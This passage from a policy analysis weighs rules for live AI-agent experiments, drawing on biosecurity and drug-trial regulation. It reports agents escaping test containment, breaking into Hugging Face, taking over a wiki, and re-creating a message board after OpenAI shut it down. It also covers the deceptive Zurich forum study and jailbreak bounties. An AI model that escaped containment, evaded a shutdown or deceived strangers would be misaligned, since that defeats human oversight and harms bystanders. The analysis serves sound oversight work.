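- **Legal:** the company promises not to sue over good-faith research.
- **Technical:** the company promises not to suspend or slow down the accounts of vetted researchers.

Researchers would have to obey the law and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. It can be hard to tell a researcher from an attacker, so Klyman and colleagues suggest that credible outsiders help review cases, in advance or after a suspension that seems unfair. They want legislators to impose safe harbours on companies that don't adopt them. The 2024 proposal was for Congress to do this through the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill whose protection for social media research probably didn't cover AI models. It also included extending the Defense Department's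 rewards for finding security flaws to cover unsafe behaviour by models.

The campaign had some early success. OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model issues research" after seeing a draft of the underlying study, and Anthropic began paying for new jailbreaks in high-risk areas. But in February 2025, Klyman and colleagues still found no major developer with comprehensive protection. The Federation of American Scientists, which published their 2024 proposal, published a memo in September 2026 proposing a clearinghouse to accredit AI evaluators, fund them and assign them to audits. Another memo in October called for published criteria for choosing the government's "trusted partners" on frontier AI. Accreditation is also a kind of status, though an organization has to earn it. Both proposals would probably help small evaluation firms more than individuals.

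A safe harbour would do little for live experiments, because a company can waive only its own right to sue, not a bystander's. It would protect someone who jailbreaks a model in a private chat, but it would be no defence if their agent then broke into a stranger's server. Legislators could therefore both adopt safe harbours and restrict live experiments. In 2024 Klyman and colleagues said that safety testing brings no additional risks. That is a reasonable view of most chatbot tests, but after July 2026 it is hard to hold about agents with internet access.

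Limits on access to models can also hurt the victims of an experiment. The security company Wallarm reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, Western commercial models refused to process the malicious code. Hugging Face instead ran a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to sort through more than 17,000 events. Wallarm concludes that restrictions weaken defenders more than attackers. One case is weak evidence for such a general claim, and Wallarm sells security products. Still, a rule about who may use unfiltered models would need to provide for organizations under attack.

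### Research that depends on not announcing itself

Suppose a university wants to know whether an online shop charges some customers more than others. It sends 20 agents to browse from different places, each posing as an ordinary shopper. If every agent announced the university's name and the purpose of the study, the shop could show them all the same price.

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which is still before Congress, could make this study illegal. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) describes two prohibitions in the bill. The first covers bots that don't disclose their identity and purpose and that use a site in a way likely to "damage, impair, or burden" its technical or commercial operation. The second forbids disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI, whether or not harm is likely. The bill's definition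 of a bot includes AI agents.

Twenty agents viewing a few pages each would not strain the shop's servers. The shop might still argue that they burdened its commercial operation, though that argument looks weak if the only burden came from publishing the results. The ban on disguise is the greater problem, because the agents run on a generative model and pose as people. Hiring a contractor would not help the university, since the bill also covers anyone who directs a bot or causes its use.

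Website owners also have a legitimate complaint. A publisher that receives millions of automated requests may be unable to tell a researcher from a company copying its articles for resale. One compromise would be to let researchers disclose the study to a regulator or an ethics board instead of to the site, provided that their agents read only public pages and do so slowly. This would allow the price study but not a repeat of the Zurich experiment, which deceived people.

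### Anthrax and Ebola research after the rules tightened

The effect of research restrictions is easier to measure in older fields. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) counts papers, authors and collaborations in anthrax and Ebola research before and after the United States tightened its rules on select agents. For comparison, it does the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover.

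By most measures, the regulated research grew. After 2002 there were more papers and more researchers, and more organizations took part. The work did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, which the team had expected. But it became much less efficient, as figures from the study in Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, show:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
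|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the rules don't explain all of the increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse, a CDC scientist who helped design the original rules in 1996, points out that the study didn't account for the kind of research or for the rising price of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Funding also surged after the anthrax letters of 2001. Papers appear years after a grant, and new laboratories take time to build, so the surge would have temporarily reduced the number of papers per dollar even without new rules. Comparison with a single unregulated bacterium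 can't correct for this effect.

The interviews make it more plausible that the rules had a real effect. Researchers told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork made some work take twice as long and that research money went to cameras, guards and walls (Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*). Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, told Grant that her clearance to enter a containment laboratory took about a month in 1998, but that newcomers were waiting six to nine months by the time of the interview. The army adds its own requirements to the federal ones, so the law doesn't explain the whole delay.

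A similar delay would do more damage to research on AI agents, because a developer may replace a model within nine months, whereas Ebola will still be there to study. Nine months is also most of a one-year master's degree. Dias and colleagues found that authors left select agent research faster than before, but found no such change in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees, in which case the turnover is weak evidence of the rules' effect.

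Researchers didn't necessarily want the rules gone. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that these pathogens should be regulated.

### Academic drug trials after the 2001 directive

The EU's Clinical Trials Directive of 2001, since replaced by a regulation, held academic researchers to much the same standards as drug companies. Most countries put it into effect between 2004 and 2006. It didn't bar any type of organization from running trials, so its history shows what rules about how trials are run can do to researchers with little money.

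EFGCP's EU-funded *Impact on Clinical Research of European Legislation* (2009) compares the numbers of trial applications that national regulators reported receiving in 2003 and 2007. Applications from non-commercial sponsors, such as universities and hospitals, fell by 25%, while those from companies rose by 11%. The 25% fall was not statistically significant, and some countries had an increase, although people often quote the figure as the effect of the EU Clinical Trials Directive.

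Hartmann (2012), in *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive*, compared the average number of applications in the three years before each country applied the directive with the average in the three years after. Figures by type of sponsor are reasonably complete for five countries:

| Country | Non-commercial applications a year | Change | Commercial applications a year | Change |
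|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 153 to 260 | +70% | 433 to 479 | +11% |
| Spain | 130 to 104 | −20% | 446 to 556 | +25% |
| Netherlands | 292 to 246 | −16% | 405 to 351 | −13% |
| France | 310 to 247 | −20% | 885 to 727 | −18% |
| United Kingdom | 592 to 256 | −57% | 656 to 576 | −12% |

If the directive had hurt academics more than companies, academic trials should have fallen further than commercial ones. That happened in Britain and Spain, though the Spanish fall in academic trials may be due to chance. In France and the Netherlands, both kinds fell by similar amounts, which suggests a more general cause. In Italy, academic trials grew much faster than commercial ones.

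The British collapse is the most striking figure, but the directive was not its only cause. Hartmann describes a strong decline since 2003, the year before the directive took effect. Britain was also reorganizing its ethics committees, and local hospital bodies were adding their own approvals. PharmaTimes' *EU Directive weighs heavily on UK academic cancer trials* reports that all eight British cancer trial units in another study said the new rules had made non-commercial trials much more expensive and harder to run. The units knew their own costs but also had an interest in lighter rules.

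*Effect of European Clinical Trials Directive on academic drug trials in Denmark* (Berendt, Hakansson and colleagues, 2008) found that Danish applications for academic and commercial trials declined steadily and identically from 1993 to 2006, with no noticeable change in 2004. A study that compared only 2003 with 2007, as EFGCP's did, could have mistaken this long-running decline for an effect of the directive. Berendt and colleagues think the directive did little harm because special units at Danish universities had been helping researchers meet the same standards since 1999.

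Counting applications can also miss a change in the kind of research people do. *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* reports that a German-speaking society for childhood cancer had 33 trials of ways to improve treatment in 2002 and two in 2017. Over the same period, the number of its clinical registries, which record what happens to patients under ordinary treatment, rose from one to 28. Many other things may have changed in those fifteen years, but researchers seem to have moved to a type of study that the rules burdened less. Researchers who study agents might similarly give up field experiments and analyse the logs of commercial products, if companies would share them.

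The European studies show convincingly that the directive added work and delay. Its effect on the number of trials varied so much between countries that national support and local bureaucracy probably mattered at least as much as the directive did. This evidence, like the evidence on anthrax, concerns rules that let any type of organization apply. A rule that excluded universities would leave them no lawful way to run live experiments.

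### What the restriction would protect

Open research also imposes burdens, which usually fall on people other than the researcher. The people who argued with invented characters on r/changemyview got nothing in return, and neither did the maintainers who had to fend off malicious code from AISI's agent. Medical researchers may not impose serious risks on strangers merely because the results would be interesting, and a defender of restrictions can fairly ask why computer scientists should be allowed to.

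Researchers can also learn a lot without involving strangers. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, so it could change one detail and run the attack again, which nobody could have done on the real internet. A ban on live experiments would therefore do little to limit what hacking researchers can learn, and might even push them towards better methods.

Simulation is much weaker for studying how people respond. The simulated strangers are usually other models, and it is hard to know whether one of them would have reacted to an unwanted thank-you note as Rob Pike did. Agents may also behave differently if they realize the setting is artificial. A realistic simulation can also cost more than a small team can afford, as *Agent Meltdowns* found. As a compromise, researchers could recruit volunteers who agree that some messages they receive over the next month may come from an AI. Their answers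 would be less natural than a stranger's, but more informative than a model's.

Most of the experiments that most need real people don't need the most dangerous models. The charity team could learn a lot about donors using an ordinary model with its filters on and a limit on messages. A ban on both kinds of experiment would prevent researchers from learning a lot about people while adding fairly little safety.

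### Ways to keep small groups in

**Small projects could be exempt.** EFGCP recommended matching the requirements to the risk, because academics run many low-risk trials of drugs already on sale. *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine*, published in October 2026, still has to argue for such a lighter framework, so it may be wise to write the exemption into a law from the start. A small budget or team would be a poor test for agent experiments, because Mythos 5 needed only one package to run code on 15 real systems. The exemption could instead cover experiments in which a filtered model writes to at most 50 people and says that it is an AI. Each team would need a yearly limit, or it could divide a mailing to 5,000 people into 100 exempt projects.

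Governments could waive fees and provide money, and Italy is an encouraging example. It exempted academic sponsors from regulator and ethics committee fees, helped with the cost of the drugs, and funded independent research with a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional budgets. It is impossible to say which measure mattered most. The anthrax researchers complained mainly about paperwork and guards, so a fee waiver alone would probably achieve little. A levy on frontier developers could also pay for staff and monitoring.

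Insurance requirements could undo some of this help. In 2009 Italy set minimum insurance requirements for clinical trials, and many institutions then limited how many their staff could start. The number of non-commercial trials fell that year for the first time in eight years. One year's decline during a recession doesn't prove that the insurance rules caused it, but a law that requires agent researchers to buy insurance should probably help small teams pay for it.

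Researchers could share test facilities, for which the Danish units are the closest precedent. A public facility for agents could offer a realistic copy of parts of the web, searchable logs and someone on duty who can stop a run. A student could then learn to handle agents without first building all this. However, one mistake in the facility would affect everybody using it, as happened with Irregular's environments, and the facility still could not supply real strangers.

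An independent researcher could run an experiment under the supervision of a registered host, such as a university or evaluator that already has permission. The regulator would need to keep a list of hosts, because a letterhead is weak evidence of who someone works for. Morse recounts that in 1995 an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group tried to buy plague bacteria. The supplier told him that he had to run an established laboratory, so he faxed false details on forged stationery, and the supplier sent him three vials.

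The host could also refuse an experiment, which is the greater difficulty. It needs to be able to stop unsafe experiments, and it would be reluctant to accept responsibility for one it couldn't stop. But it might also refuse because the results could embarrass a donor, a supplier or, if the host is a developer, the host itself. The Italian institutions rationed trials when the cost of insuring them went up, and hosts liable for a guest's agents might ration experiments too.

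Neely (2026) reports in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that, under a recent arrangement, Anthropic has given six METR staff equipment, office space and internal tools but can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into each one, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. A law could set similar terms for all hosts, require written reasons whenever one turns an experiment down, and let the researcher take the proposal to another host as long as the new host sees those reasons. Even so, METR is well known, and Anthropic had its own reasons to invite it. A graduate student with an awkward question would have much less bargaining power, and might need a public facility that has to consider every application.

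## Would experiments move abroad?

A researcher who can't find a host, or a company that doesn't want to wait for a licence, could run the experiment in another country. Their decision would depend mostly on how long the wait is and what they would lose by leaving.

### When leaving pays

An experimenter has a financial reason to leave when

cost of delay + cost of compliance > cost of moving + losses from leaving.

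Suppose a start-up wants to test a sales agent on real customers, and a licence takes six months to get. Waiting costs it $100,000 a month, or $600,000 in total, while moving the experiment abroad costs $250,000. If it loses nothing else by leaving, it saves $350,000, plus whatever it would have spent on compliance.

Now suppose the home country bans the sale of agents that their makers tested abroad, and the start-up expects to earn $2 million from home sales. Leaving would then cost $2.25 million and still save only $600,000, so the start-up stays. The ban keeps it at home as long as it expects to earn more than $350,000 from those sales.

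A faster decision would also keep the start-up at home. Without a sales ban, it gains by leaving only if the wait is longer than two and a half months, so a regulator that always answered within 60 days would give it little reason to go.

Neither remedy works well with people excluded by a status-based rule. A shorter wait for a licence doesn't help them, because they can't get one, and many of them have nothing to sell. If the rule covered only computers inside the country, the charity team could avoid it by renting a foreign server for a few dollars. A rule that covered everyone living in the country would be harder to avoid, because the team would have to emigrate or find a foreign partner to act as operator.

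### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. It refused to apply for one, and on 21 December the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The cars left for Arizona by truck the next morning, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016). Arizona's governor welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads", and the state required no testing permit.

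Uber lost little by moving its tests to Arizona, which didn't stop it from doing business in California later. Yet few companies followed. *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration* (Etehad, 2016) reports that twenty companies, including Tesla and Google, were complying with California's rules at the time. Uber itself came back, and by March 2018 San Francisco was one of its five test locations, although it also had 40 test cars in Tempe, Arizona.

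On 18 March 2018 one of the Tempe cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. The person in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one the previous autumn.

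The NTSB blamed Uber's poor safety culture for several of the failures. It also listed Arizona's "insufficient oversight" of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. These findings don't show that the pedestrian would have lived if Uber had stayed in California. Uber was also testing in San Francisco, and a permit might not have required it to put a second person in the car or check whether its drivers were watching the road.

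Arizona's leniency mainly endangered people in Arizona, and the state also had the power to end the danger. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May.

### Drug trials in Australia and China

Relocation is a bigger issue in early drug trials. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US health department, reports that China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials, in which people first receive a drug, passed the American share in 2021. But BioCentury's *U.S. still top spot for Phase I trials* (2026) puts the United States first overall for trials that started between 2021 and 2025. BioCentury used ClinicalTrials.gov, an American register that may miss trials registered only in China.

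Neither count measures relocation. China's share would rise if Chinese companies tested more of their own drugs, even if no American trial moved. Companies can also buy the results of foreign research instead of going abroad. HHS says global companies spent more than $137 billion in 2025 to license drugs and other assets from China.

Australia provides clearer evidence of relocation. IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), from an American think tank, reports that North American biotech companies sponsor 42% of Australia's Phase I cancer trials. It compares the two countries using published data and interviews with people in the industry:

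| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time from choosing a drug to the first dose | 26.5 months | 19 months |
| Cost of a Phase I trial | $1.4–6.6 million | $1.2–2.5 million |
| National regulator's role | Reviews the application and can stop the trial | Receives a notification |
| Ethics review | Usually after the regulator's review | At the same time as the scientific review |

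A company can start a trial 6 to 12 months earlier in Australia, depending on the drug. IFP estimates that a typical biotech spends about $2 million a month, so the time saved could be worth $12–24 million, far more than the company would save on the trial itself. This is an upper estimate, because some of the monthly spending pays for work the company would do anyway.

IFP blames the delay in starting American clinical trials on the preparation before the FDA's review, when companies collect more manufacturing data than the rules require because they don't know what reviewers will accept. The review itself takes 30 days and causes little of the delay. Ethics approval and hospital contracts then take about six more months. This suggests that a vague rule on AI experiments could drive experimenters abroad as effectively as a strict one.

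*Survey Finds US Biotechs Prefer Domestic First-in-Human Trials* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports similar complaints from 37 American executives. 73% chose the delays and costs of FDA holds and repeated work as the top reason companies leave, and 76% said they would rank the United States first if review were predictable. The sample is small, and an industry group that wants easier reviews ran the survey.

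Countries attract clinical trials partly for reasons unrelated to their trial rules. Australia refunds 43.5% of eligible research spending to companies without revenue, which would attract trials even if its rules were the same as America's. The availability of patients also matters. MedPath's *Avance Clinical Positions Australia as Strategic Alternative for US Biotech Clinical Trials* describes an Australian trial company that has expanded into Taiwan and South Korea, where it offers access to patients who have not yet had other treatments. At a meeting described in Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Phase 1 Trials* (2026), experts attributed China's growth partly to a deliberate state strategy.

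Companies lose little by moving trials abroad, because the FDA accepts good foreign data. The experts at the Duke meeting worried about consent and data quality in some countries, so they suggested that the FDA ask for individual patients' data and consent records and inspect or certify foreign sites. An AI regulator could copy this approach by letting companies sell agents tested abroad if they handed over the logs and showed that the tests met home standards.

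The United States is also making its own clinical trials easier to start. HHS plans to clarify what companies must submit and to try a faster review partly modelled on Australia's. This could be seen as healthy competition or a race to the bottom, and IFP's evidence favours the first view. IFP reports that Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of worse safety, though serious harm is so rare in early trials that a modest difference would be hard to detect.

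### Pathogen research and public money

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), a May 2025 order ended US federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research in countries such as China and Iran and in others with weak oversight. This research makes pathogens more harmful or harder to control.

A policy the United States Government (2026) issued in July goes further. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work both in the United States and abroad. It also bans funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", however harmless the work. In other foreign countries, agencies can fund risky research only after assessing the threat and checking that the institution meets American standards of oversight.

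These conditions also apply to federal grants spent abroad, so a scientist can't avoid them by using the money in a foreign laboratory. But the policy only encourages laboratories without federal money to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all this research by American organizations would take a new statute. The two measures show that officials worry about risky research abroad, but they don't show how much of it has moved there.

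A condition on renting a model, like a condition on a grant, could still apply if an experiment moved abroad. If the United States required its developers to keep the filters on for unlicensed customers everywhere, a team that moved would still be subject to the rule unless it switched to a foreign or freely downloadable model.

### The risk stays when the experiment leaves

Agents that move abroad can still email residents of the country they left and attack its companies, whereas Uber's cars stopped endangering people in San Francisco once they left. When an experiment relocates, the regulator loses much of its power over it, such as the power to inspect the logs or order a shutdown, and people at home are no safer. Agents also act across borders without anyone relocating, as OpenAI's did when they took over a German wiki.

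Suppose a country has 100 live experiments a year, and each does an average of $10,000 of harm to its residents, or $1 million in total. A new licence halves the harm from experiments that stay, but 40 of them leave:

| What happens to the 40 that leave | Annual harm to residents |
|---|---|
| They take their risks with them, as Uber's cars did | $300,000 |
| They do as much harm from abroad as before | $700,000 |
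| They do twice as much harm from abroad | $1,100,000 |

If the 40 experiments that move abroad do no more harm than before, the licence still helps, because the 60 that stay become safer. It does more harm than good only if moving makes experiments more dangerous. If moving doubles the harm an experiment does, the country is worse off once more than a third of all experiments leave.

Nobody knows whether moving abroad would make experiments more dangerous. A team abroad might be harder to trace and slower to respond when a victim asked it to stop. But regulators know little about most live experiments in their own countries, so they may not have much control to lose. The least careful teams might also be the most likely to leave, in which case their departure would undo a disproportionate share of the licence's benefit.

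### What Singapore and the United Arab Emirates offer

Organizations have little reason yet to move agent experiments out of the EU, the United States or Britain, because none of them has a general licence requirement. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates want AI companies to test their products there, but neither country's schemes offer general permission to experiment on strangers.

Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, presented the country as a trusted global test bed in November, according to AsiaOne's *DPM Gan calls AI-driven job anxiety 'healthy'* (2026). One of Singapore's schemes matches organizations that have built an AI application with specialist testers. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), by AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, a government agency that regulates media and communications, requires the application to be in use or intended for use, and "not purely experimental".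 The charity agents might therefore not qualify if their only purpose was research. The builder or the tester provides the test environment, and neither has to share the results with a regulator. They receive advice, introductions and perhaps some funding, but no certificate.

Other Singaporean trials have been narrower. Google and several government agencies spent about four months testing agents on tasks such as finding faults that staff had planted in government websites. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* summarizes the lessons, which include requiring advance approval for riskier actions. Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector* (2026) reports that a newer scheme will let financial institutions test agents that pay with digital money, within set limits. Participants must be financial institutions, so hobbyists can't join.

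Singapore's general framework for agents, launched in January, is guidance, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A company that moved there to avoid a strict rule might not keep this freedom for long. In October a minister told parliament that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for autonomous agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). A week later, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways, the government published a kit for testing agents (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). It also announced accreditation for outside testing firms.

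The United Arab Emirates has something closer to a licence, under a 2018 law that lets the Cabinet grant temporary permission to test new technologies, including AI. Applicants attend workshops with government bodies and companies before the Cabinet decides. Officials then study the test results and recommend permanent rules. The UAE Government's *Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE* lists licences for electric aircraft, self-driving vehicles and a type of bond, but none for agents on the web. A start-up that moved abroad to save time is unlikely to choose a country where it must wait for a Cabinet decision.

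The country also has a national laboratory that tests agents and certifies those that pass, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first national lab to test and certify AI systems*. The Next Web's *Every government has an AI strategy* (2026) reports that the government aims to deliver half of federal services through autonomous agents by 2028. A government adopting agents that quickly might be reluctant to restrict experiments, but it would also have a lot to lose if one went wrong.

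### Countries on the receiving end

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. In GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments*, Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state responsible for technology in the Maldives, describes their position: "We are not the lab. We are the third party". He points out that failures like this breach begin in jurisdictions these governments can't reach, and that a small state may have nobody it can readily compel, even when someone is clearly responsible. It may also have only one national identity system and one payment network, so a single failure could become a national emergency.

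Shareef wants governments to use their power as customers now, without waiting for a treaty. He wants them to ask sellers where an agent runs, what it can reach if it fails and who can switch it off. He also wants them to be able to investigate an attack without the seller's help, perhaps by sharing the necessary computing power with their neighbours. These precautions are sensible for agents that a ministry buys. They offer less protection against a stranger's experiment, although a government that can investigate an attack by itself will at least recover faster.

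Agents are easy to move abroad, which is a good argument against relying on a purely national restriction, especially one that excludes whole groups of people. It's also a good argument for rules that don't depend on where the computer is. For example, a country could apply its law to anyone whose agents harm people there. This would work best against companies such as OpenAI, which have assets and customers in many countries. It would rarely work against an anonymous hobbyist, and a small country might struggle to enforce a court judgment even against a large company.

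A country gains leverage by controlling access to its market. The EU can make a foreign developer choose between accepting its conditions and losing many customers. The Maldives has too small a market to do this alone, though a group of small states might manage it together. The regulator would still have to find out how a company had tested its agents, and a company could hide an embarrassing test more easily abroad than at home.

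Countries can also require foreign experimenters to appoint a local representative, as the AI Act does for tests of high-risk systems. That gives victims a name and address, but only if the experimenter complies. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose tying every agent to a registered legal person and argue that organizations should admit only registered agents. A website could then block unregistered agents from any country. This might work for agents that identify themselves, but not for those that get in by exploiting a software flaw.

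If many countries adopted such rules, careful experimenters could struggle to comply. The charity agents might write to people in 40 countries, and the team could hardly appoint a representative in each. OpenAI could afford to, so the rules would in effect favour large organizations. Countries could agree to accept one another's permits, much as the FDA accepts data from Australian trials. But drug regulators share a detailed standard for running trials, and AI regulators have not yet written one for live experiments with agents.

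## What kind of rule would work in practice?

No single rule handles every live experiment well. The most workable arrangement is probably a mixture, in which anyone may run agents among strangers after naming a responsible person and accepting some basic conditions, and only dangerous experiments need approval in advance. A comparison of four simpler designs shows why:

- **Closed list:** only frontier developers, third-party evaluators and government institutes may run live experiments.
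- **Open registration:** any organization or individual may run them after naming someone who is responsible.
- **Approval of each experiment:** a reviewer has to accept the plan, and one sponsor answers for it, as in a drug trial.
- **Conditions and liability:** nobody needs permission, but operators must follow rules of conduct, pay for the harm they cause and, if the danger is high enough, carry insurance.

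| | Closed list | Open registration | Approval of each experiment | Conditions and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator files | Proof of its type | Its name, a responsible person and the agents' accounts | A plan covering the model, filters, tools, limits, monitoring and stopping rule | Proof of insurance, for hazardous experiments only |
| Who decides | The legislature, when it writes the list | A registrar, who checks identities but not plans | A regulator or independent board | An insurer beforehand, a court afterwards |
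| What triggers a stop | Loss of status | A false entry or unanswered complaints | A breach of the plan, a serious incident or the regulator's order | A breach of the conditions or a court order |
| Main cost | Exclusion of everyone else | An hour of paperwork and someone on call | Weeks of preparation and waiting | Monitoring, logs and perhaps a premium |

A closed list of permitted organizations is easy to administer, but it doesn't stop an experiment when something goes wrong. A list of frontier developers, for example, would still have included OpenAI on the day its agents broke into Hugging Face.

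Approving every experiment could take a lot of staff. Suppose 2,000 operators each run five experiments a year. Open registration would need 2,000 entries, which operators could update themselves, while approval would need 10,000 reviews. At ten hours each, the reviews would take about 67 full-time staff, and few people have the right expertise. Each approval would also have to cover a series of similar runs, because developers do too many runs to review one by one.

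The reforms that AISI announced after its incident would make a good first draft of the conditions on conduct. Its staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI is also building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. The rule could also require agents that write to people to disclose that they are AI and stay under a message limit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the investigations. The rule could require this too.

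The conditions should define precisely what counts as stopping an experiment. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI deleted the message board its agents were using, rebuilt the system and revoked their credentials. The agents then re-created the board another way. Closing a forbidden channel therefore shouldn't count as stopping, and the operator should have to end the runs.

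Insurers have little claims history from which to price this kind of risk. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) suggests a bond instead, which is money the operator puts up in advance and can lose. In return, the law would cap the operator's liability as long as the operator kept the agent within agreed limits. A bond doesn't require anyone to calculate a premium, but it ties up money that small groups may not have. Victims would also have to bear any harm above the cap.

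### Five applicants

Suppose a frontier developer wants to test how well an unreleased model can hack. It has turned off the safeguards and believes the test is sealed. The closed list lets it run the test without review. Registration gives victims someone to contact if they can trace the agents, but it doesn't make the test safer. Only the approval design requires an outsider to review the plan first.

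The approval requirement would have to cover dangerous tests even when the developer believes the test environment is sealed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, so a developer's promise of containment should not be enough for an exemption. A reviewer could also require a stopping rule, such as ending all similar runs after a confirmed alarm. At OpenAI, that might have stopped the hacking tests on 27 June, 11 days before the escape began. Liability is also useful, because the developer can afford to pay, but it helps victims only after they have been harmed.

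A closed list of approved organizations would automatically admit a government institute such as AISI, even if it wanted to give agents open internet access during a hacking exercise. Fines are a weak deterrent for a government body, since they mostly move money from one part of government to another. An outside reviewer could ask why the agents need the whole internet. AISI would have had trouble answering, because it was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

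Two experts agree that AISI's test lacked proper monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", but that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that missing monitoring was the common failure in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. He thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may deal with the immediate problems in testing, and is wary of legislating after every incident. His view supports the conditions-and-liability design, although a regulator might still want to check that monitoring is in place before a test as dangerous as AISI's.

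The closed list would bar a small nonprofit from giving 20 agents email accounts for a month to raise money. Approval might take as long as the experiment, and that delay is hard to justify for an ordinary model with its filters on. Registration, combined with the disclosure conditions and message limits, suits this case much better.

If a doctoral student wanted to put agents on a forum to study how they argue, the closed list would bar the student too. Registration alone would permit a repeat of the Zurich study, because a registrar doesn't check whether the plan deceives people. Under the approval design, the university would sponsor the study, and an ethics board could refuse to let the agents use invented identities. The board's decision would have to be binding, unlike the one in Zurich.

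A forum has a fairly definite membership, so its members could also decide for themselves. Chandra and colleagues propose a scheme in which supporters and objectors contribute from a budget of voting credits. Each side's weight is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give four credits each have a weight of (5 × √4)² = 100. One objector who gives 36 credits has a weight of 36, despite giving more than all the supporters combined. The scheme therefore favours broad support over a few intense opinions. It is a theoretical model, and its central unsolved problem, according to Chandra and colleagues, is that the agent might manipulate the voters, which would be a particular worry in a study of persuasion.

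All four designs could make it unlawful for an anonymous hobbyist to run a downloaded model on a home computer, or attach duties to doing so, but none would stop someone who ignored the law. The closed list offers nothing to a hobbyist who would rather comply. A register could publish only a number and keep the hobbyist's name confidential unless a victim had a plausible legal claim. Some careful people would probably accept those terms.

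| Applicant | Closed list | Open registration | Approval of each experiment | Conditions and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer, safeguards off | Allowed, test not examined | Allowed, test not examined | Allowed only with adequate containment, monitoring and a stopping rule | Allowed, and able to pay for most harm |
| Government institute, open internet | Allowed, test not examined | Allowed, test not examined | Allowed if an outside reviewer accepts the need | Allowed, but fines deter little |
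| Small nonprofit, email accounts | Barred | Allowed almost at once | Probably allowed, after a disproportionate wait | Allowed with disclosure and a message limit |
| Doctoral student, forum | Barred | Allowed, even if the plan is deceptive | Allowed if a binding ethics review accepts the plan | Allowed if the agents disclose that they are AI |
| Anonymous hobbyist, downloaded model | Barred, but hard to stop | Allowed after giving a name, otherwise hard to stop | Needs a named sponsor, otherwise hard to stop | Bound by the conditions, but victims may find nobody to sue |

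The closed list admits the developer and the institute, the two most dangerous applicants, without examining their tests. It also bars the nonprofit and the student, whose experiments are easiest to make safe. Approval works best for the developer and the institute, while registration with conditions is enough for the nonprofit. The student needs an ethics review only if the plan involves deception or more than minimal risk. A combined rule could require everyone to register and meet conditions, and require approval only for experiments above some level of danger.

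### Which experiments should need approval?

Biosecurity has a possible template. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) sorts AI tools for biology into four levels of risk. Anyone may have a tool at the lowest level. At the second level, someone who wants the full model must show a legitimate affiliation; at the third, a reason to use the tool; and at the fourth, a specific project that needs it. The checks are one level lighter for people who use the tool through the developer's servers, because the developer can watch what they do and cut them off.

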